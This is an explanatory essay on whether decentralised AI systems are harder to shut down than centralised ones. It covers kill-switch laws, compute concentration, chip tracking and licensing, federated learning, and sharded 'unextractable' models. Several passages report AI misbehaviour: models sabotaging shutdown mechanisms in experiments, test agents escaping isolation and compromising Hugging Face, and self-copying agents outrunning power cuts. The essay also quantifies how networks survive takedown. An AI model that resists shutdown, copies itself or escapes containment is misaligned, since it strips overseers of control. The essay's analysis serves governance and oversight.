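# Whether decentralised AI systems are harder to shut down than centralised ones

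## What shutting down an AI system means, and the ways a system can be spread out

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping the computation that builds or runs it, or deleting the files that could be used to restart it. How hard that is depends largely on who owns the computers and who holds the files. A company that keeps both in its own buildings can shut its system down whenever it chooses, and a government can order it to. If a system runs on machines owned by thousands of strangers, there may be nobody a government can order to shut it down. Some writers favour keeping AI in a few large sites because those sites can be shut down. Others warn that decentralised networks will make shutdown impossible, and a third group thinks many independent AI systems are safer than a few, even if nobody can turn them all off.

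Legislators have begun to ask for off switches. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the Act leaves open who may order the halt and on what evidence. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that such proposals leave unclear who would activate the switch and what it would shut off.

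### Training, weights, inference and agents

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. Training requires compute, meaning specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) and the processing they do. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP.

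The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into one building. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way around this arrangement, reports that links usually carry hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines, while internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between machines. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs working in step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

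All this produces a file. A model with 8.6 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. It requires a machine with enough memory to hold the weights and enough processing power to do the arithmetic at a tolerable speed, which is far less than training requires. As *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out, the sites that can run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that can train one. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple M3 Ultra computer, which comes with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, can run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Serving a million users still takes a data centre.

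An AI agent is a model joined to a program that acts on its output. Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model produces only a request, and a separate program, which holds the account password, sends the email. Because that program is ordinary software, somebody can stop the agent by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. The separate parts of an agent may also sit on different machines with different owners: the model in one company's data centre, the program on a customer's server, and the accounts with a dozen other firms.

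### Five things that "shutting down" can mean

The mildest form of shutdown is halting a training run. Developers regularly save the half-finished weights in files called checkpoints and can resume from the latest one. The Llama 3 405B run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty chips or memory, and Meta restarted it each time. A deliberate halt is just as easy to undo as long as the checkpoints survive. It also doesn't affect models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats the power to restrict training as separate from the powers to restrict inference and post-training, the further training that improves a finished model's abilities. It argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to restrict inference.

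Stopping one running copy is also easy for whoever controls the machine. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* in September 2026. The owner can start the copy again from the weights, losing at most any unsaved working memory. But unplugging does not undo what the agent has already done. As Perez observes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and someone has to find and close each of them.

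A company can instead withdraw a service from its users while the model stays intact on its servers. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four degrees of withdrawal that a hosting platform might document in advance: slowing the rate at which customers may use a model, suspending one customer, retiring one version of the model, and closing the platform altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them. It had restored access by July 1. This required permission and a new safety filter, but Anthropic did not have to rebuild the models because their weights still existed.

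Stopping every running copy is much harder, because someone must first know where all the copies are. Vermeer, who thought a local cutoff "technically trivial", called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". Even if every copy were stopped, anyone holding the weights could load the file and start the system again. That reversibility helps a government that orders a stop by mistake, but a government that wants the system to stay off has to worry about everyone else who could restart it.

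Destroying every copy of the weights is the only permanent way to shut down an AI system, and even then a developer that still has the data, code and compute can train a similar model. A company can prove that it deleted a file, but not that no one copied it first. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download (open weights), there is no realistic way to recall them. Barnett and colleagues therefore focus on keeping dangerous weights from spreading, through security at the developer, limits on open release, or models that run only on particular hardware. They found no working prototype of such hardware-restricted models.

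### Spread over many sites, or over many owners

People use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably for AI systems that are not housed in one building. Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers should keep the terms separate. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, a community contributes the compute and no central entity coordinates the run. Kryś and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a grid, by the number of sites and the number of parties supplying the compute.

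| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and contributors) |

Dividing an AI system among several parties hinders shutdown more than dividing it among several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, mainly because power on that scale is hard to find in one place, but a single order to OpenAI would have covered all of them. The startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights, on GPUs on several continents, connected over the ordinary internet. The machines worked separately and merged their results only about every 38 minutes. To seize the hardware, an authority would have had to deal with each contributor.

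The grid counts contributors, but decentralised training is defined by the absence of a coordinator, and a network can have both many contributors and a coordinator. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a network with many owners can keep a centre. All the machines may merge their results through one server, or one organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. A peer-to-peer network has neither kind of centre, because the participants' machines (its nodes) deal directly with one another and admit newcomers without anyone's approval. In 2025 they knew of no training system that was fully peer-to-peer. On a strict reading, then, a decentralised system runs on the hardware of many independent owners, with no organisation able to direct them all, and INTELLECT-1's corner of the grid also includes systems that don't meet this definition. The difference matters because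 a shutdown order can be sent to any coordinator that remains.

Counting sites and owners does not show which aspects of AI are concentrated. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online essay, separates the development of models, the provision of AI services, and control over what the systems do day to day. A few firms might develop all the best models and license them to hundreds of hosts. Or a few hosts might serve billions of users, who each set their own tasks for the AI. The essay reports clear signs that development was becoming concentrated and somewhat weaker evidence that service provision was too, while control looked more diffuse.

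A reader replied that these are linked, because whoever dominates development or provision can cut everyone else off, so users keep control only as long as the providers allow it. The author answered that Amazon, which rents out servers and depends on the revenue, in practice lets customers run what they like, though it has the final say in a conflict. That is a reasonable account of everyday control, but the reader's objection is stronger for shutdown, which is the kind of conflict where the provider's final say matters. A model on one company's servers is no harder to turn off when a billion people direct it, though the company may be much less willing to do so.

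### Who could stop each of five systems

The first case is a model that only its developer runs, on computers it owns or rents. If nobody has stolen the weights, the developer can halt training, withdraw the service, stop every copy and delete the weights. If the computers are rented, the data-centre operator can also cut them off. Customers' agent programs would still exist after the shutdown, but they could no longer call the model.

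A company may also license a model to a client that runs it on its own servers. Colgan and colleagues base their main scenario on such a deal. A mid-sized firm licenses the closed weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on capacity it leases in a data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. The developer could cancel the contract, but the model would keep running until the firm or the data centre operator turned it off. The people who understand the model best therefore cannot shut it down themselves, even though the weights are secret and only a few parties hold them.

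The developer of an open-weight model can close its own service but not anyone else's. Each person or company that runs a copy can stop that copy. However, running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in data centres with known owners. Kryś and colleagues regard that need for chips as a concrete point of intervention, but it does not help with stopping a copy on a desktop computer.

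In a volunteer network like INTELLECT-1, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. A volunteer can withdraw a machine at any time, but the rest carry on because the designers expect machines to fail and let the network reorganise without them. A coordinator, if there is one, can end the joint run but cannot delete the copies that volunteers have kept. Each volunteer with a copy is then in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

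A network can instead shard the model, so that each node holds only part of the weights, and can pay people to take part. The company Pluralis Research designed Agora, a sharded system, to keep the value of the finished model with the contributors. Its public run in 2026 trained an 8.6-billion-weight model, Pluralis-8B, over 40 days on 330 contributed nodes. The software split the model into seven stages that data had to pass through in order, gave each node one stage, and kept many copies of every stage.

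Sharding can make a network easier to shut down. No participant can leave with a working model, so stopping the network need not leave hundreds of complete copies behind. Every stage is also necessary, so losing all the nodes that hold any one stage would stop the whole network. However, the network can assign newcomers to whichever stage is short of machines, and payment gives people a reason to join. Whether anyone could stop such a network centrally depends on how much control its builders have kept. Pluralis kept a lot of control over the Pluralis-8B run. It operated the gatekeeper that admitted nodes, and its own machines did all the averaging that kept duplicates in agreement and saved the checkpoints from which contributors started. Those checkpoints suggest that Pluralis itself could have assembled the full weights, even if the contributors could not. Avraham and colleagues write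 that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Their goal is a protocol that needs no central orchestration. A network that achieved this would face what Alexander Long, a co-author of *Agora*, has named the No-Off problem, which is that no single party could halt it.

### Whether a stop exists, and whether the system works against it

In all five cases, the question has been whether there is a machine, account, file or organisation through which somebody can stop the system. Whether the system itself acts to prevent this is a separate question. In Perez's comparison, a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a capable enough agent can work out how the mechanism meant to halt it operates and act to defeat it. Some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments. But a model that never did so would still be hard to stop if it ran on ten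 thousand machines whose owners wanted it running.

The reverse combination has already occurred. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company was testing and meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One organisation was responsible for all the agents and had the means to switch them off. But Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

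The two questions overlap when an agent can copy itself to other computers. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis of power cuts to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Such an agent could start in a single building with a single owner and, by copying itself, leave that owner in much the same position as the publisher of an open-weight model.

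## The case that concentrated compute gives governments an off switch, and why concentrated data gives less

The case for concentration starts from the fact that every AI system needs chips to run on, wherever its weights are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gives the fullest version of this case. It points out that people can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make. Governments that want some control over AI should therefore look first to the hardware.

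They want governments to be able to stop a system, know who is building what, and direct chips towards useful projects. The four properties they find in compute all bear on shutdown. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

### What each property adds to the power to stop a system

A government has to find a machine before it can shut it down, and large AI clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a very large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the largest class, existed in 2023.

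A government can find a data centre without knowing what runs inside it. Most data centres also do ordinary computing, and a satellite photograph cannot identify a particular model. To identify one, the operator has to monitor its customers and report on them, which reduces the customers' privacy. A government that knew only the address could still cut the power, but it would also cut off any bank or hospital that rents servers there. Sastry and colleagues add that a determined owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet shown this could work for an AI supercomputer.

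Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The holder can disconnect it from the network or power supply, and can remove a hacker once the intrusion is discovered. Two people cannot use the same processing power at once, so seizing a chip deprives its user of it, whereas seizing one copy of a file leaves every other copy working. Excludability also helps authorities when they don't know who runs a system. Police who cannot identify the owner of a website selling illegal drugs can have the host shut down its server, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly turn to a compute provider after an AI incident.

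Because compute is quantifiable, an authority can set a limit and check whether people are keeping to it. The number of operations a cluster can perform is roughly

operations = chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time.

Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs for Llama 3 405B, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 54 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore calculate the most training it could be doing, without seeing any code. Inspectors could also verify a halt in training by counting the chips and checking that they are idle.

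The chip supply chain is the most concentrated part of the system. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly replace them. But control over manufacturing gives a government very little power over a system that is already running, because installed chips would keep working even if TSMC closed. It does slow the growth of future systems, and it helps with later shutdowns by providing a chance to record where chips go and build in a stopping mechanism.

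Sastry and colleagues accept that their argument is much stronger for training than for small deployments. A single copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips, too few for a satellite to detect, and they think it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of AI. They want governments to control development because some deployments will escape control. Compute therefore gives a government much more power over large training runs and services with millions of users than over a stolen copy of a model in a small server room.

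### How concentrated AI compute is now

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s so that it can add them up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and those of all Chinese companies combined at just over 5%.

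Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, though estimates by country vary with what they count. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its research, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI dataset, which covers large GPU clusters as of May 2025, puts the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The 10% figure for China is lower partly because it leaves out smuggled chips, and it also omits capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

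Chip design is concentrated too. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of all AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The companies that own the chips are mostly not the ones that build the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. Renting partly helps a government that wants a shutdown, since the chip owner can act if the developer refuses to. But OpenAI rents from several companies, including Microsoft,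 Oracle and CoreWeave, and a government would have to order all of them to act or else rely on OpenAI. Even OpenAI's cooperation might not be enough, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers. OpenAI has no operational control over that capacity, which may equal about a quarter of what OpenAI itself uses.

Even when a few companies own most of the compute, the remainder can be large. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 comes to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 29% outside the five big owners is nearly six million. Its median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is only about 3% of the world total, but it would be enough for forty clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3 405B, if someone could gather the chips. Concentration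 makes it easy to stop a known system at a known company, but stopping everyone depends on reaching the last few per cent of compute, where the estimates are least reliable.

### Proposals for turning concentration into a switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to be prepared to stop AI development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They distinguish between a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models, and an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a Halt possible. They favour both, but argue for the Off Switch separately. They think people who disagree about whether to stop AI development could still agree that humanity should be able to stop it. The same machinery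 would also help governments deal with terrorism and other threats to national security.

This is a reasonable way to split the question, since nobody can improvise chip inspections during an emergency. But the machinery could still do harm. Barnett and Scher rate their own preferred path as a medium risk for locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime. They also list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, and much of their agenda is open questions, including how much compute inspectors would have to monitor after a Halt began.

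Any such machinery would need a list of where the chips are. The United States briefly had the beginnings of one under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. Its interim threshold was 10^20 operations per second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the precision of the arithmetic. It counted only machines in a single data centre, so a network spread over many sites would have escaped it. Sastry and colleagues also suggest an international registry of AI chips, which remains a proposal.

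Registers go out of date when chips change hands. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise tells his interviewer, Tavenner, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can divert it at each step. One remedy is to check the chip's location by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

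The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require such a check on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the permitted methods as inspections, company attestations and location signals. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him they could track the chips. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill.

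The Chip Security Act would not create an off switch even if Congress passed it. The version that a House committee approved in March, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for mechanisms that verify whether a chip has gone somewhere illegal. The quoted passage includes no provision for disabling the chip, and it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, which excludes the large majority that stay in the United States. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" inspections give an owner time to move the evidence. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that location checks would produce leads for investigators at a feasible cost but have "significant shortcomings". Nvidia has also begun some oversight of its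 own. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a wider compliance programme, which requires specialised AI cloud firms outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help detect smuggling.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their permission

A smuggled chip hidden in a shielded room with no internet connection cannot receive an order to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal or handle that a train driver has to keep pressed.

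In Petrie's design, small circuits called security blocks sit throughout the chip. Each controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and keeps a count of how many more operations it will allow. The count starts at zero when the chip powers up. To raise it, the block generates a long random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key and returns it. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its count, then subtracts one for every operation. When the count reaches zero, the block disables its part of the chip. The owner can't reuse an old licence because each is valid for only one random number.

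The security comes from repeating the block throughout the chip, so that a thief would have to disable thousands of blocks individually without damaging the working circuits next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie intends the design to defeat a secret billion-dollar project to unlock chips in bulk, and treats a hostile state with its own chip engineers as the more ambitious test.

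The design cannot switch chips off immediately, because each chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance, even after the authoriser stops issuing licences. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate work. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but cause more accidental shutdowns. The signing key is also a weak point, since a thief could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

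Since the blocks have to be added during manufacture, chips already in use would not have them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a quicker version in which the chip's built-in software, or firmware, counts the work done and halts the chip when it exceeds the licensed amount. The goal is deployment within a year, ideally by updating chips that customers already own. Petrie regards firmware as a useful first step but more vulnerable than the blocks to a skilled physical attack, since it may have a single point of failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes slowing chips whose licence has run out, without stopping them. All three works describe designs that manufacturers would still have to adopt, and governments would have to decide who issues the licences.

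| Mechanism | What it would do to a running system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting of large clusters | Show where to send an order | Required from 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| International chip registry | Show where to send an order | Proposed |
| Location checks on exported chips | Show that a chip has moved | Bill before Congress; Nvidia is introducing its own monitoring |
| Licences in firmware or hardware | Stop or slow the chips after the licence expires | Published designs |
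| Worldwide Off Switch | Stop frontier AI activity everywhere | Proposed |

### Why holding the data gives less control

Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties. Data scored much lower than compute, even though a developer that keeps its training data in one place seems to give governments a second thing to seize.

| | Compute | Data | Trained model |
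|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | High |

Data is easy to copy, and any number of people can use the same copy at once. Removing a published dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Much of the text that developers train on also comes from the open internet, where a competitor can collect it again.

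The timing of a data seizure matters even more. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The finished weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the model doesn't use the original text to answer questions. If an authority seized the entire training set the day after the run ended, the model would work exactly as before. Seizing the data during the run would halt training, but an authority able to do that could stop the machines instead.

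Private data is a partial exception. A hospital that has never released its scans can refuse to let anyone train on them, which can prevent a system that needs them from being built. Refusal can also make a shutdown last longer, because a developer that has deleted its weights and lost its only source of the data may be unable to retrain the model. This control is fragile, though, because one leak ends it permanently, and companies are investing heavily in producing training data with less human involvement.

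Federated learning shows how little the location of the data has to do with the off switch. In this method, which Google developed to improve the keyboard on Android phones, the data stays with its owners and the model travels. A central server sends the current weights to a group of participants. Each participant trains the model for a while on its own data and returns the adjusted weights, or just the changes. The server then averages the results, giving more influence to participants with more data:

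new weights = sum over participants of (participant's examples ÷ all examples) × participant's weights.

The server sends out the new weights and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. The data may sit on a million phones, and the server never sees any of it. Yet whoever runs the server can end the joint training by turning it off, because nobody else combines the results. Pluralis held a similar position in the Pluralis-8B run, where its own machines did the averaging.

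The server works as an off switch only during training, because the participants keep the weights they have received, as in INTELLECT-1. A participant who withdraws keeps its data out of future rounds, but the weights retain what the model has already learned from it. Engineers can also have the participants do the averaging among themselves, which removes the central switch without dispersing the data any further.

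Data gives the most immediate control when a deployed system needs a live supply of it. A bank's fraud detector, for example, has to see today's payments. The bank can stop it from doing its job by cutting the feed, even without knowing where the model is, just as the owner of an email account can revoke an agent's password. Copying the data helps much less here, because a copy of last month's ledger doesn't show today's payments or let anyone make one. The custodian of a live record can therefore deny people access to it much as the owner of a chip can deny them access to the chip. But cutting off the record stops only the work that depends on it. The model keeps running and can do anything for which it has other data or accounts.

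### Whose off switch it is

The argument so far shows that a developer, a landlord or whoever authorises a chip could stop a system, but not that a government could. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for governments, company executives and international coalitions alike, so their case for compute as a means of control leaves open who would use it.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish two connections that a government may have to an AI company, which may be headquartered in the country or operate there under foreign ownership. Countries often have more of one connection than the other. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are based in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither connection alone "establishes government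 control". If an American company runs a model in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysia can cut the power and the United States can put pressure on the company, but each government needs a law that authorises the order and someone who will carry it out.

The United States is in the strongest position because most of the chips are on its territory and all five of the largest owners are based there. Concentration gives most other governments little control. They can block their citizens' access to an American service but cannot shut down the model. A worldwide halt would require an agreement with the United States and China, which is why Barnett and Scher emphasise international coordination. They also describe a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and a large, visible data centre makes that threat more credible. A government can make this threat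 without jurisdiction over the data centre, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

Whoever held the signing key could stop licensed chips wherever they were. An authoriser in Washington could let the licences for chips in Kuala Lumpur expire without asking Malaysia. Petrie doesn't settle who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. A country that distrusted the authoriser would have good reason to buy unlicensed chips, and Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to supply many such buyers.

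## The case that a decentralised system has no off switch

A government that wants to stop an AI system by shutting off its chips needs to find someone who controls the chips and will obey an order. Alexander Long founded Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, to build large models that no such person controls. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, set out the plan and warned of what he considers its main danger, that no single party could turn the resulting models off. His warning deserves attention partly because he had a commercial reason not to give it. He still thinks the plan would lower the risks from AI overall.

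### How Protocol Learning would work

Long expects companies to stop giving frontier models away, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He doesn't think volunteers can supply enough computing power to train such models themselves. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked in March 2020 at about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, when more than two million devices were helping to simulate coronavirus proteins. The H100 chips that Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone had a theoretical peak roughly 300 times higher. Long concludes that a network can compete with companies only if it pays its participants.

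Participants would lend their machines to a training run and receive ownership in the form of credentials, in proportion to the work they do. Anyone who wants to use the finished model would need credentials, so participants could sell access to customers, who would use the model much as they now use a company's online service. Credentials for a useless model would be worthless, so Long expects participants to favour useful ones.

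The same network would run the finished model. As in Agora, each machine would hold one part (a shard), and the network would keep spare copies of every part.

The scheme fails if anyone can copy the whole model. A rival could run the copy in an ordinary data centre and answer requests more cheaply than a network of scattered machines, which would make the credentials nearly worthless. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, therefore requires that no participant or group can extract a working copy for less compute than it would take to train the model from scratch. Long calls such models "unmaterializable" because the full weights never exist in one place.

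Splitting the model doesn't stop a thief from collecting every part, since they could keep leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the parts while the model runs. At regular intervals, a machine multiplies its outgoing weights by a random matrix, the machine with the next part multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse, and both discard the matrix. The changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers.

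Single numbers can stand in for the matrices. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply the input by 30. Doubling the first number and halving the second gives 12 and 2.5, whose product is still 30. A thief who took the first part before the change and the second part after it would have 6 and 2.5, whose product is 15 instead of 30.

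Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and the models' predictions barely changed. They then tested what a thief could do by joining mismatched parts of the larger model and retraining the result, which took at least 60% of the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. That falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, although 60% of the cost of a frontier model would still deter most thieves. The experiments simulated a network on a single machine, and the protection weakens if a large share of the participants are dishonest.

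### Why participants would keep the model running

A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power. In Long's network, the model keeps working as long as the remaining machines can together hold all of it, so a hundred participants might leave without stopping it. Long writes that to shut it down, all the participants would have to withdraw their machines "within a short time-frame". That overstates how many must leave, because by his own reasoning the model stops once any part of it is missing from the remaining machines. But he is right that they would have to act quickly, since a slow withdrawal gives newcomers time to copy the parts that remain.

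Copying part of a model to a new machine can be quick. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes Node-0, a public run in which Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights. A machine that joined partway through downloaded about 2.4 gigabytes from another machine that held the same part. At 80 megabits per second, about the slowest connection Snewin mentions, the download takes four minutes. A single surviving machine could therefore supply its part to many new machines within hours.

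Long's main argument is that participants would lose money by stopping the model. Those who leave give up their income, and the model keeps running without them. Stopping it would make everyone's credentials worthless, including those of people who had already left, and would also require potential newcomers to turn down the chance to earn. Participants have more to lose with a better model, so Long expects them to be most reluctant to stop the most capable models.

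He adds that a model able to influence people might persuade them to contribute more machines, either because its training went wrong or because its trainers wanted it to. It wouldn't need to be self-aware to do this. The argument also works without persuasion, because a profitable model would attract machines anyway.

The dependence on money is also a weakness. If Long is right that volunteers cannot supply enough compute, a network that stopped earning would shrink. An authority that couldn't reach the machines could try to block the payments instead. This would do the most damage during training, which needs the most machines. Once a model is finished, a small group of enthusiasts might be able to keep it running at their own expense.

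A decentralised model is even harder to shut down if no one can extract its weights. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone host a harmful service "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use, but these participants would have a financial reason to keep it running because they earn money from it.

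Since Long expects participants to govern the model collectively, a network could let them vote to shut it down. This would be an off switch of a kind, but a government couldn't use it without persuading a majority. The losing side could also keep running the model if its machines still held every part of it.

### How many machines an authority would have to remove

A made-up example shows how much protection the spare copies give. Suppose a network splits a model into 20 parts and gives each part to 10 nodes, making 200 nodes in all. An authority tries to shut them down and succeeds with each one independently with probability p. A part disappears only if the authority removes all 10 of its holders, which has probability p^10. The model survives if all 20 parts do:

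chance that the sharded model survives = (1 − p^10)^20.

Now suppose that each of the 200 nodes holds a complete copy of the model instead. The authority has to remove every node, so

chance that some complete copy survives = 1 − p^200.

| Chance of removing each node | Sharded model survives | Some complete copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 56% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
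| 90% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 87% |

The sharded model would almost certainly survive the loss of half its machines, but probably not the loss of four-fifths. The authority needs a success rate of about 71% per node for an even chance of stopping the sharded model, compared with about 99.7% for complete copies. Letting people copy a model freely therefore makes it much harder to stop than splitting it up does, even though the sharded network sounds more decentralised.

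Sharding also means that an authority that knows which 10 nodes hold a particular part can stop the model by removing just those 10, or 5% of the network. A network of complete copies has no such weak point. To hinder thieves, Long and colleagues would assign machines to parts at random and conceal which part each machine has. This would also hinder an authority, which would have to remove nodes blindly. But some program still needs a record of where to send the data. In Node-0, the programs that routed data between machines stored the layout of the whole network, so an investigator who obtained one could have identified the nodes that held a single part.

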